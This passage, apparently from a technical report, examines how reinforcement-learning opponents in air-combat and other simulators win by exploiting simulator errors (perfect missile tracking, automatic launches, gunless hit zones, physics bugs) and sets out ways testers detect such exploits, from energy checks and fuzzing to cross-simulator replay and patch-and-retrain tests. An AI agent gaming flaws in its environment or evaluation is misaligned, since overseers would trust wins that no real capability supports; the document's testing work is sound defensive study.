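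A real missile has to measure that direction with a small radar or heat sensor in its nose, which can be noisy, deceived or pointed the wrong way. Scukins and colleagues describe no such sensor, and their one-on-one fights assume each aircraft's position is known without interference. In a simulator like this, a learned opponent's missiles would never lose their target.

The simulator gives the agent less information about incoming missiles. Scukins and colleagues reason that a missile is too small for radar to track at long range, so they give the agent the place and time of the launch but not the missile's current position. Even so, the agent always knows that a missile is on its way, whereas a real aircraft may not detect the flash of a launch tens of kilometres away.

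### Diving away and flying across the beam

When Scukins and colleagues trained an agent to evade missiles fired from 40 to 80 kilometres away, it learned to dive and fly away from the launch point. Pilots practise the same tactic. We can see why it works by considering a missile whose motor has burned out. If drag is the only force slowing it, its speed v after a distance x is

$$v = v_0\,e^{-k\rho x}$$

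where v₀ is its starting speed, ρ the density of the air and k a constant that depends on the missile's shape and weight. Air at 1,000 metres is about 2.4 times as dense as at 9,000 metres, so a missile that could coast for 24 kilometres before losing half its speed at the greater height would lose it in 10 kilometres at the lower one. Flying away makes the missile cover more of that distance. The benefit comes from real physics that the simulator includes, so the tactic is sound, although the exact range at which it works depends on how closely the public estimates match a real missile.

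In some simulators, the agent could not have learned to dive for this reason. *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (Strand, Gorton and colleagues, 2023), from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, describes a simulator that leaves out gravity and air pressure to run faster. It sets limits on acceleration and turning instead.

In this simulator, diving would not slow a missile, and an aircraft could climb away from a pursuer without losing speed. An opponent that won by climbing this way would be exploiting the simulator. Leaving out these effects did no harm in the experiment that Strand and colleagues report, in which an agent learned to fly in formation at a constant height.

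Another common way to escape is to fly across an enemy radar's beam. Many fighter radars pick out aircraft from the ground behind them by their speed towards or away from the radar, which shifts the frequency of the echo. An aircraft flying at right angles to the beam is doing neither, so its echo looks like the ground's and the radar filters it out. If the aircraft flies at speed v and at an angle θ to the line between it and the radar, it disappears when

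$$|v\cos\theta| < v_f$$

where v_f is the speed below which the filter removes echoes. With an aircraft at 300 metres a second and a filter set at 30, for example, the pilot has to stay within about 6 degrees of a right angle. The radar must also be looking down, because there is no ground echo to hide in against the sky.

This tactic is real, but a simulator can make it useless or far too effective. In BVR Gym's one-on-one fights, it is useless for hiding because the enemy's position is always known. A system under test that had learned to use it properly would gain nothing and might look badly designed. If a simulator instead includes the filter but makes the radar lose a target the instant it enters the 6-degree band, a learned opponent with the radar's exact position could hold the perfect angle and vanish at will. A real pilot has only a rough idea of the radar's direction, and a real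 radar can predict where a lost target will reappear. The enemy may also have a heat sensor or another aircraft watching from a different angle.

LEAD's simulator keeps an aircraft's true position separate from what enemy sensors detect, and users can train an agent on either. A learned opponent could therefore have realistic or perfect knowledge depending on one setting, so a tester would need to check that setting.

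### Who has to guide the missile, and who decides to fire it

After firing a long-range missile, a pilot usually needs to help guide it until the missile's own sensor takes over. *Autonomous Agent for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2023), a plan for a learned agent in a Brazilian Air Force simulator, includes this as an action called "Support". While guiding the missile, the pilot has to keep the radar pointed towards the enemy, who may be shooting back. Turning away early is safer but may waste the missile.

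If a simulator's missiles need no guidance from the aircraft that launched them, that dilemma disappears. A learned opponent could fire at maximum range, turn round at once and escape while its missile kept receiving the target's exact position. Scukins and colleagues describe no rule in BVR Gym that would make a missile miss because the launching aircraft had turned away. They don't report that their agent exploited this or any other simplification.

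Countermeasures such as chaff, clouds of metal strips that confuse a radar, are easy to oversimplify too. A designer might give each release an independent 30 per cent chance of defeating a missile. Ten releases would then defeat the missile 97 per cent of the time, and an agent would soon learn to release everything it carried. Real releases are not independent, because a missile that can distinguish the first cloud from an aircraft can probably distinguish the tenth. Leaving countermeasures out makes every missile more dangerous than it should be.

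BVR Gym also simplifies the decisions in its one-on-one fights. Each aircraft carries two missiles and always starts from the same position, and the enemy follows a script that puts its own safety first. The agent makes one decision every ten seconds, flying 3 kilometres in that time at 300 metres a second, so it can't win through fast reactions. But a fight lasts at most 16 minutes, or 96 decisions, and a policy might win by learning one sequence of decisions that happens to beat this script from this starting position. Scukins and colleagues varied the starting conditions when they trained agents to evade missiles, so the diving tactic is more convincing than the one-on-one results.

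Missiles in these fights launch automatically as soon as the conditions are right. Scukins and colleagues automated the launches to speed up training, because a badly timed shot wastes a missile and the agent may wait two to four minutes to see the result. At first the enemy nearly always shot the agent down with its first missile. As the agent got better at dodging, the enemy fired its second missile more often, and the agent eventually won more fights than it lost.

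An agent could take advantage of an automatic launch by flying just close enough to trigger a shot, turning away, and repeating this until the enemy had no missiles left. The published results don't show that the agent did this. If a learned opponent did it to a system under test, the tester would need to know whether the simulator or the system's own software had decided to fire. The win is an exploit if the simulator fires on the system's behalf, but if the system's own software fires whenever a target comes within a fixed range, a real enemy could make it run out of missiles in the same way.

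## How do testers find simulator exploits?

The StarCraft researchers watched their agents play and saw them leaving the battlefield. Watching is the easiest way to find an exploit, but it depends on someone noticing that a behaviour is odd. Automatic checks on recorded fights, programs that hunt for bugs, a second simulator, and an adversary that learns to make the system under test fail all take more effort. The evidence on these other methods comes from games, robots and cars, so applying it to air combat is an inference.

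### Scores, replays and statistics

Teams usually track training by reward or win rate. Neither can reveal an exploit, because both can rise whether the policy is gaining real ability or exploiting errors in the simulator.

Self-play makes scores even harder to interpret. If both sides improve together, each may keep winning about half its fights while its tactics change completely. Baker and colleagues point out that a rating such as Elo shows whether an agent is getting better than its earlier versions, but not whether it has learned a new skill or improved an old one. A seeker would beat its former self more often whether it had just discovered box surfing or had only learned to run around walls faster.

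Replays show what the agents did, but nobody can watch them all. If a fraction p of fights contains an exploit, the chance that n randomly chosen replays include at least one is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If an exploit appears in 2 per cent of fights, a tester who watches 50 randomly chosen replays has a 64 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes 149 replays. Testers can improve the odds by starting with the quickest wins and with fights that ended in unusual places, but they still have to recognise the exploit when they see it.

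Behaviour statistics cover every fight. In hide-and-seek, they showed most changes of strategy, though box surfing changed them only slightly. Baker and colleagues expect good statistics to become difficult and costly to design as simulated worlds grow.

In air combat, useful statistics would describe how each fight was won, such as the distance, angle and closing speed at every hit, the smallest gap between the aircraft, and the rule that ended the fight. A chart of the angles at which Heron's agent scored its hits would probably have shown a large cluster of head-on attacks, which safety rules stop human pilots from practising. Comparing it with the same chart for scripted opponents would have made the cluster stand out. Testers would still have needed further tests to tell whether the head-on attack was sound.

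### Checks on what is physically possible

A program can examine each step of a recorded fight for events that physics rules out. Energy is a good place to start. An aircraft can trade height for speed and speed for height, but in still air only its engine can raise the total. Engineers express that total as specific energy, the height the aircraft would reach if it could turn all its speed into height:

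$$E_s = h + \frac{v^2}{2g}$$

Here h is the height in metres, v the speed in metres a second and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. Even with no drag, the gain over a time Δt cannot exceed

$$\Delta E_s \le \frac{T_{\max}}{W}\, v_{\max}\, \Delta t$$

where T_max is the engine's greatest thrust, W the aircraft's weight and v_max its highest speed during that time.

Suppose a fighter's maximum thrust equals its weight. The log shows it at 3,000 metres and 250 metres a second, then five seconds later at 3,600 metres and 300 metres a second. Its specific energy has risen by about 2,000 metres, from 6,186 to 8,187. The engine could have added at most 1,500 metres, which is the thrust-to-weight ratio of 1 times the speed of 300 metres a second times 5 seconds, so at least a quarter of the gain did not come from the engine. Both heights and both speeds are ordinary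 for a fighter, so checking height or speed alone would have found nothing.

The limit ignores drag, so some exploits can stay within it. In a simulator without gravity, this fighter could climb at 200 metres a second while holding a speed of 300 metres a second. Its specific energy would rise by 200 metres a second, within the limit of 300 metres a second, even if drag would limit the real aircraft to half that climb rate. Testers can tighten the check by using the aircraft's measured climb performance at each height and speed instead of its thrust. If the simulator includes wind, the check needs some tolerance because moving air can add energy.

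Turns have a similar limit. In a level turn at speed v and turn rate ω, in radians a second, the load on the aircraft as a multiple of gravity is

$$n = \sqrt{1 + \left(\frac{v\,\omega}{g}\right)^2}$$

An aircraft turning at 30 degrees a second at 250 metres a second experiences a load of 13.4 g. An airframe with a limit of 9 g could turn at only about 20 degrees a second at that speed.

Checking for overlapping bodies takes more care. Two aircraft that approach each other at 900 knots close by about 152 feet in a tenth of a second. If the log has ten entries a second, they can fly through each other between two entries without overlapping in either. The program should therefore calculate their closest approach. If r is the position of one aircraft relative to the other and u its relative velocity, and both fly straight, the closest approach comes at a time

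$$t^* = -\frac{r \cdot u}{|u|^2}$$

after the entry, and the distance at that moment is |r + u t*|.

A program can check each gun hit by tracing it back to a shot. It calculates when the shell must have left the barrel, then checks that the gun was firing at that moment, that it was aimed where the target was about to be, and that nothing stood in between. Every hit in the AlphaDogfight simulator would fail this check, whoever scored it, because the simulator had no shells. A violation in every fight usually indicates a simplification in the simulator. If only the learned opponent commits the violation, an exploit is more likely, but a learned opponent may also make better use of a simplification available to everyone.

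An energy check that accounted for the power supplied by their joints would probably have caught Karl Sims's twitching swimmers. Box surfing is harder to catch. A momentum check should detect the unexplained push, but agents walking on the floor received it too, so the check would have flagged them constantly unless someone had exempted walking.

Some exploits break no physical law, such as when an agent walks off a battlefield or a radar reports an exact position. To catch these, testers also need a list of what the opponent may know and do, and a program that compares the log with the list.

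### Agents and programs that hunt for bugs

Recorded fights contain only the situations that the agents happened to reach, but bug hunters create new ones. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained at the games company Electronic Arts to test small three-dimensional levels. An agent earned reward for moving towards a goal and lost the same amount for moving away. With five computers, the system carried out about 30,000 actions a second, which the team equates to 3,000 human players.

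In a level called "Exploit", the team left out the collision surface of one wall so that players could walk through it. A scripted agent that followed the game's own map of walkable routes never used the gap. Early in training, the learning agent's positions were spread fairly evenly across the level, but by the end they had narrowed to a nearly ideal route through the wall.

The "Stuck Player" level had five areas that trapped anyone who entered. Agents earned no reward for finding these traps, but they stumbled into them while exploring. Bergdahl and colleagues plotted where each training episode ended, and all five traps were visible on the map. A team that kept only the final policy could have missed the traps, because a trained agent would presumably have learned to avoid them.

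Since the researchers planted these faults, the experiments can't show how many unknown faults such agents would find. The agents are also most likely to find faults that help them reach the goal or stop them moving. In a combat simulator, testers could train several disposable opponents with different rewards, including one rewarded for breaking the energy check.

Testers can look for simulator errors without an agent by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of altered inputs and looking for wrong results. Wrong results are hard to recognize in physics engines, because the engines rarely crash and nobody can say in advance where a group of colliding balls should end up. *PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023) relies on the fact that, under certain conditions, a correct engine cannot take two different starting states to the same final state.

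One testing program slightly changes a simulation's starting state, then adjusts the change to make the original and changed runs end in the same state. If the final states match while the starting states are still clearly different, the physics engine has computed the motion wrongly. If the program can't make the final states match, the fault is in the engine's gradients, which are its calculations of how each input affects the result.

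Xiao and colleagues tested four engines (Google's Brax, NVIDIA's Warp, Taichi, and Stanford's Nimble) in two scenarios each. Of 80,000 inputs, 5,932 (7.4 per cent) produced errors. Many were errors in the engines' gradients, which matter less here because standard reinforcement learning doesn't use them. The researchers count another 341, which showed no obvious fault, as possible false alarms.

Some of the bugs look exploitable. When several objects collided at once, Nimble applied each impulse twice, doubling the total momentum. An agent that could cause such collisions would gain speed with no physical cause. Brax modelled contact only at the end of each time step, although objects can touch at any point during it. A user had independently found the same fault after getting poor training results.

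Bugs that depend on several simultaneous collisions are hard to find by chance, so the fuzzer first tried the inputs least like those known to cause no error. This found 13 to 195 per cent more errors, depending on the scenario. The starting states also had to be possible. More than 70 per cent of the random positions that Xiao and colleagues generated for a robot arm were impossible, some with the palm inside a hard surface, and Brax simulated them without a warning. They therefore began with a valid state and ran the engine forward to collect others. Testers of a combat simulator could similarly start from moments in recorded fights.

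The rule about starting and final states assumes there is no friction and the motion isn't chaotic. Drag brings two slightly different aircraft speeds closer together, so similar final speeds would not prove that a flight model was wrong. A fuzzer for air combat would need other rules, and the energy limit is one candidate. Fuzzing also doesn't show whether any policy has learned to use the simulator errors it finds.

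### Running the fight in a second simulator

Xiao and colleagues considered simulating the same starting state in several engines and comparing the results. They decided against this test because engines can give different results even when none of them is faulty. Engines may use different equations for the same material, and some ways of calculating motion in steps drain energy from moving objects while others preserve it.

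In cross-simulator replay, testers run the same policy or scenario in a second, independently built simulator and check whether the opponent still wins. They compare outcomes instead of exact positions. The policy has to control its aircraft live, because if testers only play back its recorded control inputs, small differences between the simulators build up uncorrected and even a sound manoeuvre may fail.

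In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues measured how often results from one simulator hold in another, using two commercial car simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They tested a system that detected pedestrians and warned the driver. A search algorithm varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed to bring the two dangerously close. It generated 400 dangerous scenarios in each simulator, all on a straight road with no buildings or shadows. The system failed to detect the pedestrian in 229 of the PreScan scenarios and 236 of the Pro-SiVIC ones.

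These totals are almost equal, but only 78 of the 229 PreScan failures (34 per cent) recurred in Pro-SiVIC. In 106 of the others, the car and pedestrian no longer came dangerously close, and in 45 the system detected the pedestrian. Of the 236 Pro-SiVIC failures, 212 (90 per cent) recurred in PreScan. A tester who had rerun only the Pro-SiVIC failures would have concluded that the simulators agreed well.

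Borg and colleagues could not fully explain the discrepancies between the two simulators, which differed in their sensor models and in how cars and people moved, including how pedestrians used their arms when running. The only consistent finding about when the system failed was that it did badly above 72 kilometres an hour. The team recommends using several simulators, and measures that depend less on each simulator's internal workings. For example, the pedestrian's distance from the warning zone was fairly consistent between the two, while the predicted time to collision often differed greatly. Moving the tests from one simulator to the other took considerable engineering work, including a two-month research visit.

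Disagreement between simulators would be more useful if it helped predict failures elsewhere. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) tested this by using two general-purpose driving simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, which they call "digital siblings", to predict failures in a third simulator that closely models a real 1:16-scale car. Three neural networks, each in two versions, steered a car along thousands of generated roads, and a run failed if the car left its lane.

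For each type of road, the researchers multiplied the car's failure rates in the two simulators. If the car fails in 90 per cent of runs in one and 10 per cent in the other, the product is 9 per cent. The method therefore predicts frequent failure only when the car fails often in both simulators, and it can hide a real failure that only the better simulator reproduces.

In four of the six cases, the product correlated better with failures in the third simulator than either sibling did alone. The clearest gain was for a network called Dave-2, where the product's correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.65 and 0.58 for the separate siblings. In one case the product did worse than either sibling. The gains are modest, and they were measured against another simulator, though Biagiola and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks steered the real model car much as they steered its simulated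 copy.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) uses several simulators during the search for failures. This was more effective at finding failures common to the simulators than searching in just one. The paper recommends rerunning any failure found in one simulator in another. It also reports that the Udacity simulator seemed more reliable as an independent check than as part of the search, where it introduced spurious failures. The optimizer's curse would produce this pattern, because a search picks out the errors of whichever simulators it uses, but there may be other causes.

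The same method can search for scenarios in which the simulators give different results. For a learned opponent, testers would search for policies that win in one simulator and lose in the other, which is a direct way to look for simulator exploits.

A worse result in the second simulator doesn't prove that the first result was an exploit. The ball-balancing policies in the experiment by Muratore and colleagues did worse in a second engine, although nobody had identified an exploit. Testers can allow for this by also testing a conventional opponent, such as a scripted one, in both simulators. Suppose the learned opponent's win rate falls from 80 to 45 per cent and the scripted opponent's falls from 60 to 50. The learned opponent's rate fell by 25 percentage points more, and testers should look for the reason.

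Agreement between two simulators is reassuring only if they are independent, which is less common than it seems. BVR Gym and the AlphaDogfight simulator both calculate flight with JSBSim, so any flaw in JSBSim's F-16 model would affect both. Simulators can also share assumptions without sharing code. Selmonaj and colleagues, like the AlphaDogfight designers, represented a gun as a zone in front of the aircraft. An attack that works because shells are not simulated could succeed in both simulators and fail in a real fight. Biagiola and colleagues require their sibling simulators to have different physics engines, but for combat the sensors, weapons and scoring rules would have to differ too.

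### An adversary that looks for likely failures

In adaptive stress testing, an adversary controls the disturbances in a scenario, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements, and learns to make the system under test fail. It loses reward for every unlikely disturbance, so it looks for the most probable failure. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, define the reward step by step. Over a whole run of n disturbances, it adds up to

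$$\text{total reward} = \begin{cases} \displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(a_i \mid s_i) & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -\infty & \text{if time runs out first} \end{cases}$$

A failure might be a collision. P(a | s) is the probability of disturbance a in state s, according to a model of what happens in the real world. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure has the highest total.

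Suppose one crash needs ten disturbances, each with a probability of 0.1. Another needs one disturbance with a probability of 0.001 and nine everyday ones with a probability of 0.5 each. The natural logs of these probabilities add up to −23.0 for the first crash and −13.1 for the second. The second is therefore about 20,000 times as likely, and training steers the adversary toward it.

This reward discourages implausible disturbances but not the use of simulator errors, so an adversary that causes a crash through a collision bug loses no reward for using the bug. Koren and colleagues deal with part of this problem by finding failures in a crude simulator that needs little compute, then trying to reproduce them in a more accurate one.

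In one method, testers first record a crash in the crude simulator. They then train an adversary in the accurate simulator, starting a few steps before the recorded crash. Once the adversary can cause a crash from there, they restart training from a slightly earlier moment, and repeat this until they reach the beginning of the recording. Random variation during training lets the adversary depart from the recording where the two simulators differ. If the starting point moves back five times in a row without a crash, testers reject the original failure as spurious.

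Koren and colleagues tested this with a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles an hour. The table compares how many simulation steps the adversary needed to find a crash.

| Simplification in the crude simulator | Steps in the crude simulator | Accurate steps, searching directly | Accurate steps, starting from the crude crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1 | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 (44%) |
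| Every quantity rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 (28%) |
| No filter to smooth sensor readings | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 (42%) |
| Simple noise instead of a simulated laser scanner | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 (5%) |

In the first three cases, the team also tried reusing the policy that the adversary had learned in the crude simulator. This cut the number of steps in the accurate simulator to 34, 6 and 6 per cent of what a direct search needed. In other trials, reusing the policy found no failure, while training a new one did. The team also used the method on DriveSim, an industrial simulator from NVIDIA, where it found a crash in 4,060 steps and ten hours, but they did not run a direct search there for comparison.

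The savings depend on how little computation the crude simulator needs. In the sensor-filter case, a new policy needed 112,000 crude steps to save 26,200 accurate ones, so the method reduces total computation only if a crude step takes less than about 23 per cent of the computation of an accurate one. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that starting from crude failures may make the search miss failures that occur only in the accurate simulator. They don't intend the method to estimate how often a system will fail overall.

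The rejected failures are the most interesting ones for someone looking for simulator exploits. If an adversary can easily cause a crash in the crude simulator but never in the accurate one, the crash probably depends on something the crude simulator gets wrong. Koren and colleagues argue that their method rejects such failures with little computation, but in all five of their case studies the adversary found a crash in the accurate simulator. Their results therefore don't show how often a rejected failure is spurious and how often the search stopped too soon.

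## How can testers tell an exploit from a tactical insight?

After searching for exploits, testers have a list of suspicious wins and still need to decide which ones a real enemy could repeat. They can work through six steps:

1. Name the simulator assumption on which the win depends.
2. Correct that assumption and run the same policy again.
3. Train a policy in the corrected simulator and see whether the behaviour returns. This is the patch-and-retrain test.
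4. Repeat the training with the assumption set to other values that could be true.
5. Ask whether the enemy has the equipment to behave this way and would accept the losses.
6. Show the results to experts and ask what the simulator still leaves out.

The sequence as a whole is only a proposal, but researchers have used most of its parts separately. Zhou and colleagues replayed a fixed robot policy after correcting a constant in the physics engine. Karl Sims patched his simulator and evolved new swimmers, although he wanted to repair the simulator, not to judge a tactic. DeepMind trained versions of AlphaStar under action limits that ranged from a tenth of the normal limit to no limit. The question about equipment and losses has the least precedent. In *ML Prediction Models to Identify Novel Beyond Visual Range Tactics*, a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Li and Castor (2026) name rules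 of engagement and acceptable risk among the factors later work should include.

### Finding the assumption behind a win

Counting how fights ended can help testers narrow the search for an exploit. Pope and colleagues recorded whether each evaluation fight ended by gunfire or because an aircraft dropped below the minimum height. The agent they entered in the AlphaDogfight final won 191 of 300 fights, 183 with the gun and 8 through the height rule. An error in the simulated gun could therefore affect far more of its wins than an error in the height rule.

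Testers then need to state the assumption precisely enough for a programmer to change it, such as "an aircraft inside the cone always loses health" rather than "the gun is unrealistic".

If several assumptions could explain the wins, it may be quicker to change the policy's inputs first. For example, testers might add noise to the policy's reading of the enemy's roll rate and leave everything else alone. If the wins stop, the policy probably relied on that measurement, and testers can then check whether a real sensor would supply it. The policy may also have failed because it had never encountered noisy data, so the result doesn't prove that it relied on the roll rate.

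*Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* (2026) argues that a high reward is a weak basis for trusting a policy, and that engineers should also find out which measurements the policy uses, how it uses them and which physical mechanism it exploits. Researchers call this kind of analysis explainable reinforcement learning. In early studies of flow past a cylinder, learned control actions were synchronized with the eddies forming behind it, which suggested that the policy was using a natural instability that also occurs in flow past real cylinders.

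*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a method called reward decomposition, which researchers have applied to close air combat. Many agents predict a single total for the future reward that each action will bring. With reward decomposition, an agent makes a separate prediction for each kind of reward:

$$Q(s, a) = \sum_c Q_c(s, a)$$

Here Q is the expected future reward from taking action a in state s, and c is a kind of reward, such as reward for pointing at the enemy or for staying behind it. The method might have exposed the StarCraft agents that kept shooting down the same shields, because their expected reward from damage would have been high. It is less useful for detecting simulator exploits, because an agent that relies on an impossible gun and an agent that shoots well with a realistic one would both get most of their expected reward from hits.

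Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues (2025) adapted explanation methods to simulated air combat in *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics*. Inquirer Tech's *Chinese air combat AI can explain its actions* reports on a system whose explanations let an experienced pilot find its mistakes. Both deal with the agent's decisions, but an exploit can be an excellent decision given the simulator's errors, so explaining the decision may not reveal those errors. Researchers found all of the documented exploits, from the twitching swimmers to the StarCraft agents that left the field, by watching replays or tracing a strange result back through the code, and none through an explanation method.

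Li and Castor tried predicting results instead. They trained statistical models on 53 features of simulated two-against-two fights, such as distance, speed and remaining missiles. The agents came from DARPA's AIR programme, which is developing autonomy for groups of aircraft that fight beyond visual range. One model predicted the winner with 87.8 per cent accuracy after a minute. Testers could use such a model to find the moment that decided a fight and check what the simulator was calculating then. Li and Castor also examined whether the models could predict tactical errors and novel game plans. But a model trained on simulated results will score an exploit as a good way to win, and a novel plan may be either an insight or an exploit.

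### Why replay and retraining answer different questions

Replaying the old policy in the corrected simulator shows whether that policy depends on the error, but testers need to retrain it there to find out whether the tactic does. A policy combines a general tactic with many small adjustments to the simulator it learned in, such as when to start aiming and when to turn away. Correcting the simulated gun can spoil those adjustments even if the tactic is sound, so the old policy may fail where a retrained one succeeds with the same tactic.

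If π is the old policy, π′ the retrained one, S the original simulator and S′ the corrected one, the fall in the win rate on replay has two parts:

$$V(\pi, S) - V(\pi, S') = \big[V(\pi, S) - V(\pi', S')\big] + \big[V(\pi', S') - V(\pi, S')\big]$$

The first bracket is the loss that remains after retraining, and the second is the loss that retraining recovers. The agent may recover that loss by learning a different tactic, so testers also have to check how the retrained policy wins.

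| Old policy in the corrected simulator | Retrained policy | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Still wins | Retraining not needed | The win does not depend on this assumption |
| Loses | Wins in the same way | The old policy was tuned to the error, but the tactic works without it |
| Loses | Wins in another way | The old tactic probably needed the error, and the new one needs its own diagnosis |
| Loses | Loses | The tactic needed the error, or the retraining failed |

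Either test can mislead. Pope and colleagues found that the same agent in the same scenario sometimes won on one type of graphics processor and lost on another. The outputs of its neural networks differed by only about a millionth, but at 50 steps a second the differences built up. Before correcting anything, testers should rerun the old policy in the original simulator on the computer they will use for the replay.

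A correction can also break something else. For example, Zhou and colleagues limited how fast the physics engine could push objects apart, which made a robot fail more often at one task even though it had not been exploiting anything. If a scripted opponent's results fall as far as the learned opponent's, testers should suspect the correction.

Retraining is much slower than replay. Lockheed Martin's low-level policies took up to a month to reach their best performance, and the selector took up to another week. Retraining also has to run about as long as the original training, because a behaviour may appear late, as box surfing did. Continuing from the old policy saves time, but the agent may keep an old habit, or improve just from the extra practice. Testers who do this should give a second copy the same extra practice in the original simulator for comparison. Starting from scratch avoids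 both problems and shows whether an agent learns the tactic again.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a learned opponent wins 90 of 100 fights, mostly by attacking head-on. The simulated gun has no dispersion, so testers add a realistic scatter of shells. Without retraining, the opponent then wins 52 of 100 fights. After retraining with dispersion, it wins 85 of 100. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated with Wilson's method, which works well for high and low percentages.

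| Test | Wins in 100 fights | 95% interval for the true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy, no dispersion | 90 | 83% to 94% |
| Old policy, with dispersion | 52 | 42% to 62% |
| Retrained policy, with dispersion | 85 | 77% to 91% |

For two win rates p₁ and p₂, each measured over n separate fights, an approximate 95 per cent interval for the difference is

$$p_1 - p_2 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

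The win rate falls by 38 ± 11 percentage points on replay and recovers by 33 ± 12 after retraining. Both changes are far too large to be luck. The remaining gap between 90 and 85 wins is 5 ± 9 points, so it could easily be chance. If the gap stayed at 5 points, testers would need about 335 fights with each version for the interval to exclude zero.

The old policy was therefore tuned to the artifact. Testers can check whether the tactic still works by looking at how the retrained agent wins. Suppose 72 of the original 90 wins came from head-on attacks. If 66 of the 85 new wins did too, the head-on attack works without a perfect gun. If only 6 did, the agent has found another way to win.

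The intervals cover luck in the fights but not in the training, because every fight in a row of the table uses the same policy. Another training run might produce a different tactic. If a behaviour fails to return in any of n separate runs, the highest rate of return still compatible with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is 63 per cent for three runs and 26 per cent for ten. Baker and colleagues averaged their main hide-and-seek results over three runs. It is much easier to show that a tactic survives. If it returns and wins in even one run, it can work in the corrected simulator.

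### When nobody knows the right value

Testers can correct a missing law of physics because they know the law, but they may know only a range for the scatter of an enemy's gun. In that case, they can train agents at several values within the range and compare each with an agent that has to fight without the tactic, for example because it loses reward for firing from ahead.

The next table continues the invented example. One milliradian of scatter is one foot at a distance of 1,000 feet.

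| Scatter of the shells | Wins by the head-on agent | Wins by the agent without head-on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 milliradians | 88% | 60% |
| 4 milliradians | 85% | 62% |
| 6 milliradians | 68% | 63% |
| 8 milliradians | 47% | 64% |

The head-on agent does better until the scatter reaches about 6.5 milliradians. If the real value lies between 3 and 5, the tactic is sound. If it could be anything from 4 to 8, more simulated fights won't show whether the tactic is sound, because that depends on learning more about the gun.

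Training a single agent on many random variations encourages its policy to work under many conditions, but the policy's average win rate doesn't show where a tactic stops working. In 2025, according to Aerospace America, students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on agents that evade missiles, using simplified and randomised simulations. They hoped the agents' skills would carry over to a real aircraft.

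### What the enemy has and would risk

A tactic can obey the laws of physics and still be unavailable to the enemy that the agent represents. That enemy may lack the sensors to fly it, or may find it too costly. Let p be the chance that an attack destroys its target and q the chance that the attacker is lost, and let V be the value of each aircraft to the side deciding whether to attack. Ignoring everything else at stake, the attack is worthwhile if

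$$p\,V_{\text{target}} > q\,V_{\text{attacker}}$$

Suppose an attacking aircraft has a 0.5 chance (p) of destroying its target and a 0.6 chance (q) of being lost. The two chances can add up to more than 1 because both aircraft may be lost. A drone worth 10 units that attacks a crewed fighter worth 80 gains 40 units on average and loses 6. A crewed fighter worth 80 that makes the same attack also gains 40 but loses 48. The attack therefore makes sense for the drone but not for the crewed fighter.

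Designers can change how much risk an agent takes. Ben Bell of Heron Systems told Sandboxx News that his team's agent gave equal weight to damaging the enemy and protecting itself, and that the team could make it more careful. Testers who want to represent a particular enemy should choose that balance deliberately rather than accept whatever the first reward produced.

### How far to trust experts

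Experts come last because their first reactions to an unfamiliar tactic are unreliable. Go players who knew the game thoroughly thought move 37 was an operator's mistake. Lucas Baker was explaining the match to colleagues in DeepMind's London office when the move appeared. Taken aback, he said that he would not expect to see it in a human game. He was right about how people play, but that didn't show whether the move was good. Marc Lanctot, who was in the room, told Dharna and colleagues that the group spent the next hour or two unsure how the game would unfold.

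Poker players had similar trouble with very large bets. Libratus, a program that beat leading professionals in 2017, sometimes bet around 10,000 dollars when the pot held only a hundred or two. Its developer Noam Brown says many top players had ignored this tactic because they associated it with bad players. At the end of each day, the professionals received a record of every hand the program had held, including those it never showed, and they still lost. Even a full record may not be enough for experts to learn how to beat an unfamiliar tactic.

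These stories come from a collection of surprises, which is likely to leave out the many odd moves that experts rightly dismissed. They also come from board and card games, which a computer can simulate exactly. Testers would need to know pilots' error rates to judge how much their opinions help. Suppose 70 of 100 strange wins are exploits and 30 are insights, and that pilots reject 80 per cent of the exploits and half of the insights. They reject 56 exploits and 15 insights, so their rejection of a win raises the chance that it is an exploit only slightly, from 70 to 79 per cent.

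Published work on air combat offers little to replace these invented rates. Pope and colleagues had a former pilot and an Air Force officer watch a few playbacks of each low-level policy, and the team adjusted the rewards in response. They report no scores and no comparison with human flying. Gorton and colleagues describe a survey of what 25 pilots wanted from simulated aircraft in training. The pilots considered predictable behaviour essential for basic training and wanted aircraft in full missions to follow doctrine. These preferences suit a training aid, but a pilot who holds them may mark down an unfamiliar tactic that works.

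In a fair test, pilots would sort a mix of recordings, some showing sound tactics and others showing exploits that researchers had planted, without knowing who or what was flying. Enough material for such a test has existed for some time. Aptima's *Despite AI imperfections, the ‘best of’ AI adversaries could improve Fighter Pilot* reports that eight US firms built AI pilots for the Air Force Research Laboratory, and that these flew as the enemy in more than 70 scenarios.

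The best reason to consult experts is that they know constraints that no simulator contains. Major Justin Lee, an F-35 instructor, told Sandboxx News that the hardest part of a dogfight is perceiving what the enemy is doing. Pilots watch for tiny changes in the direction of the enemy's lift, which show where the enemy is about to turn. The AlphaDogfight simulator gave each agent the enemy's roll rate as an exact number, so Lee's remark identifies an assumption that testers could correct.

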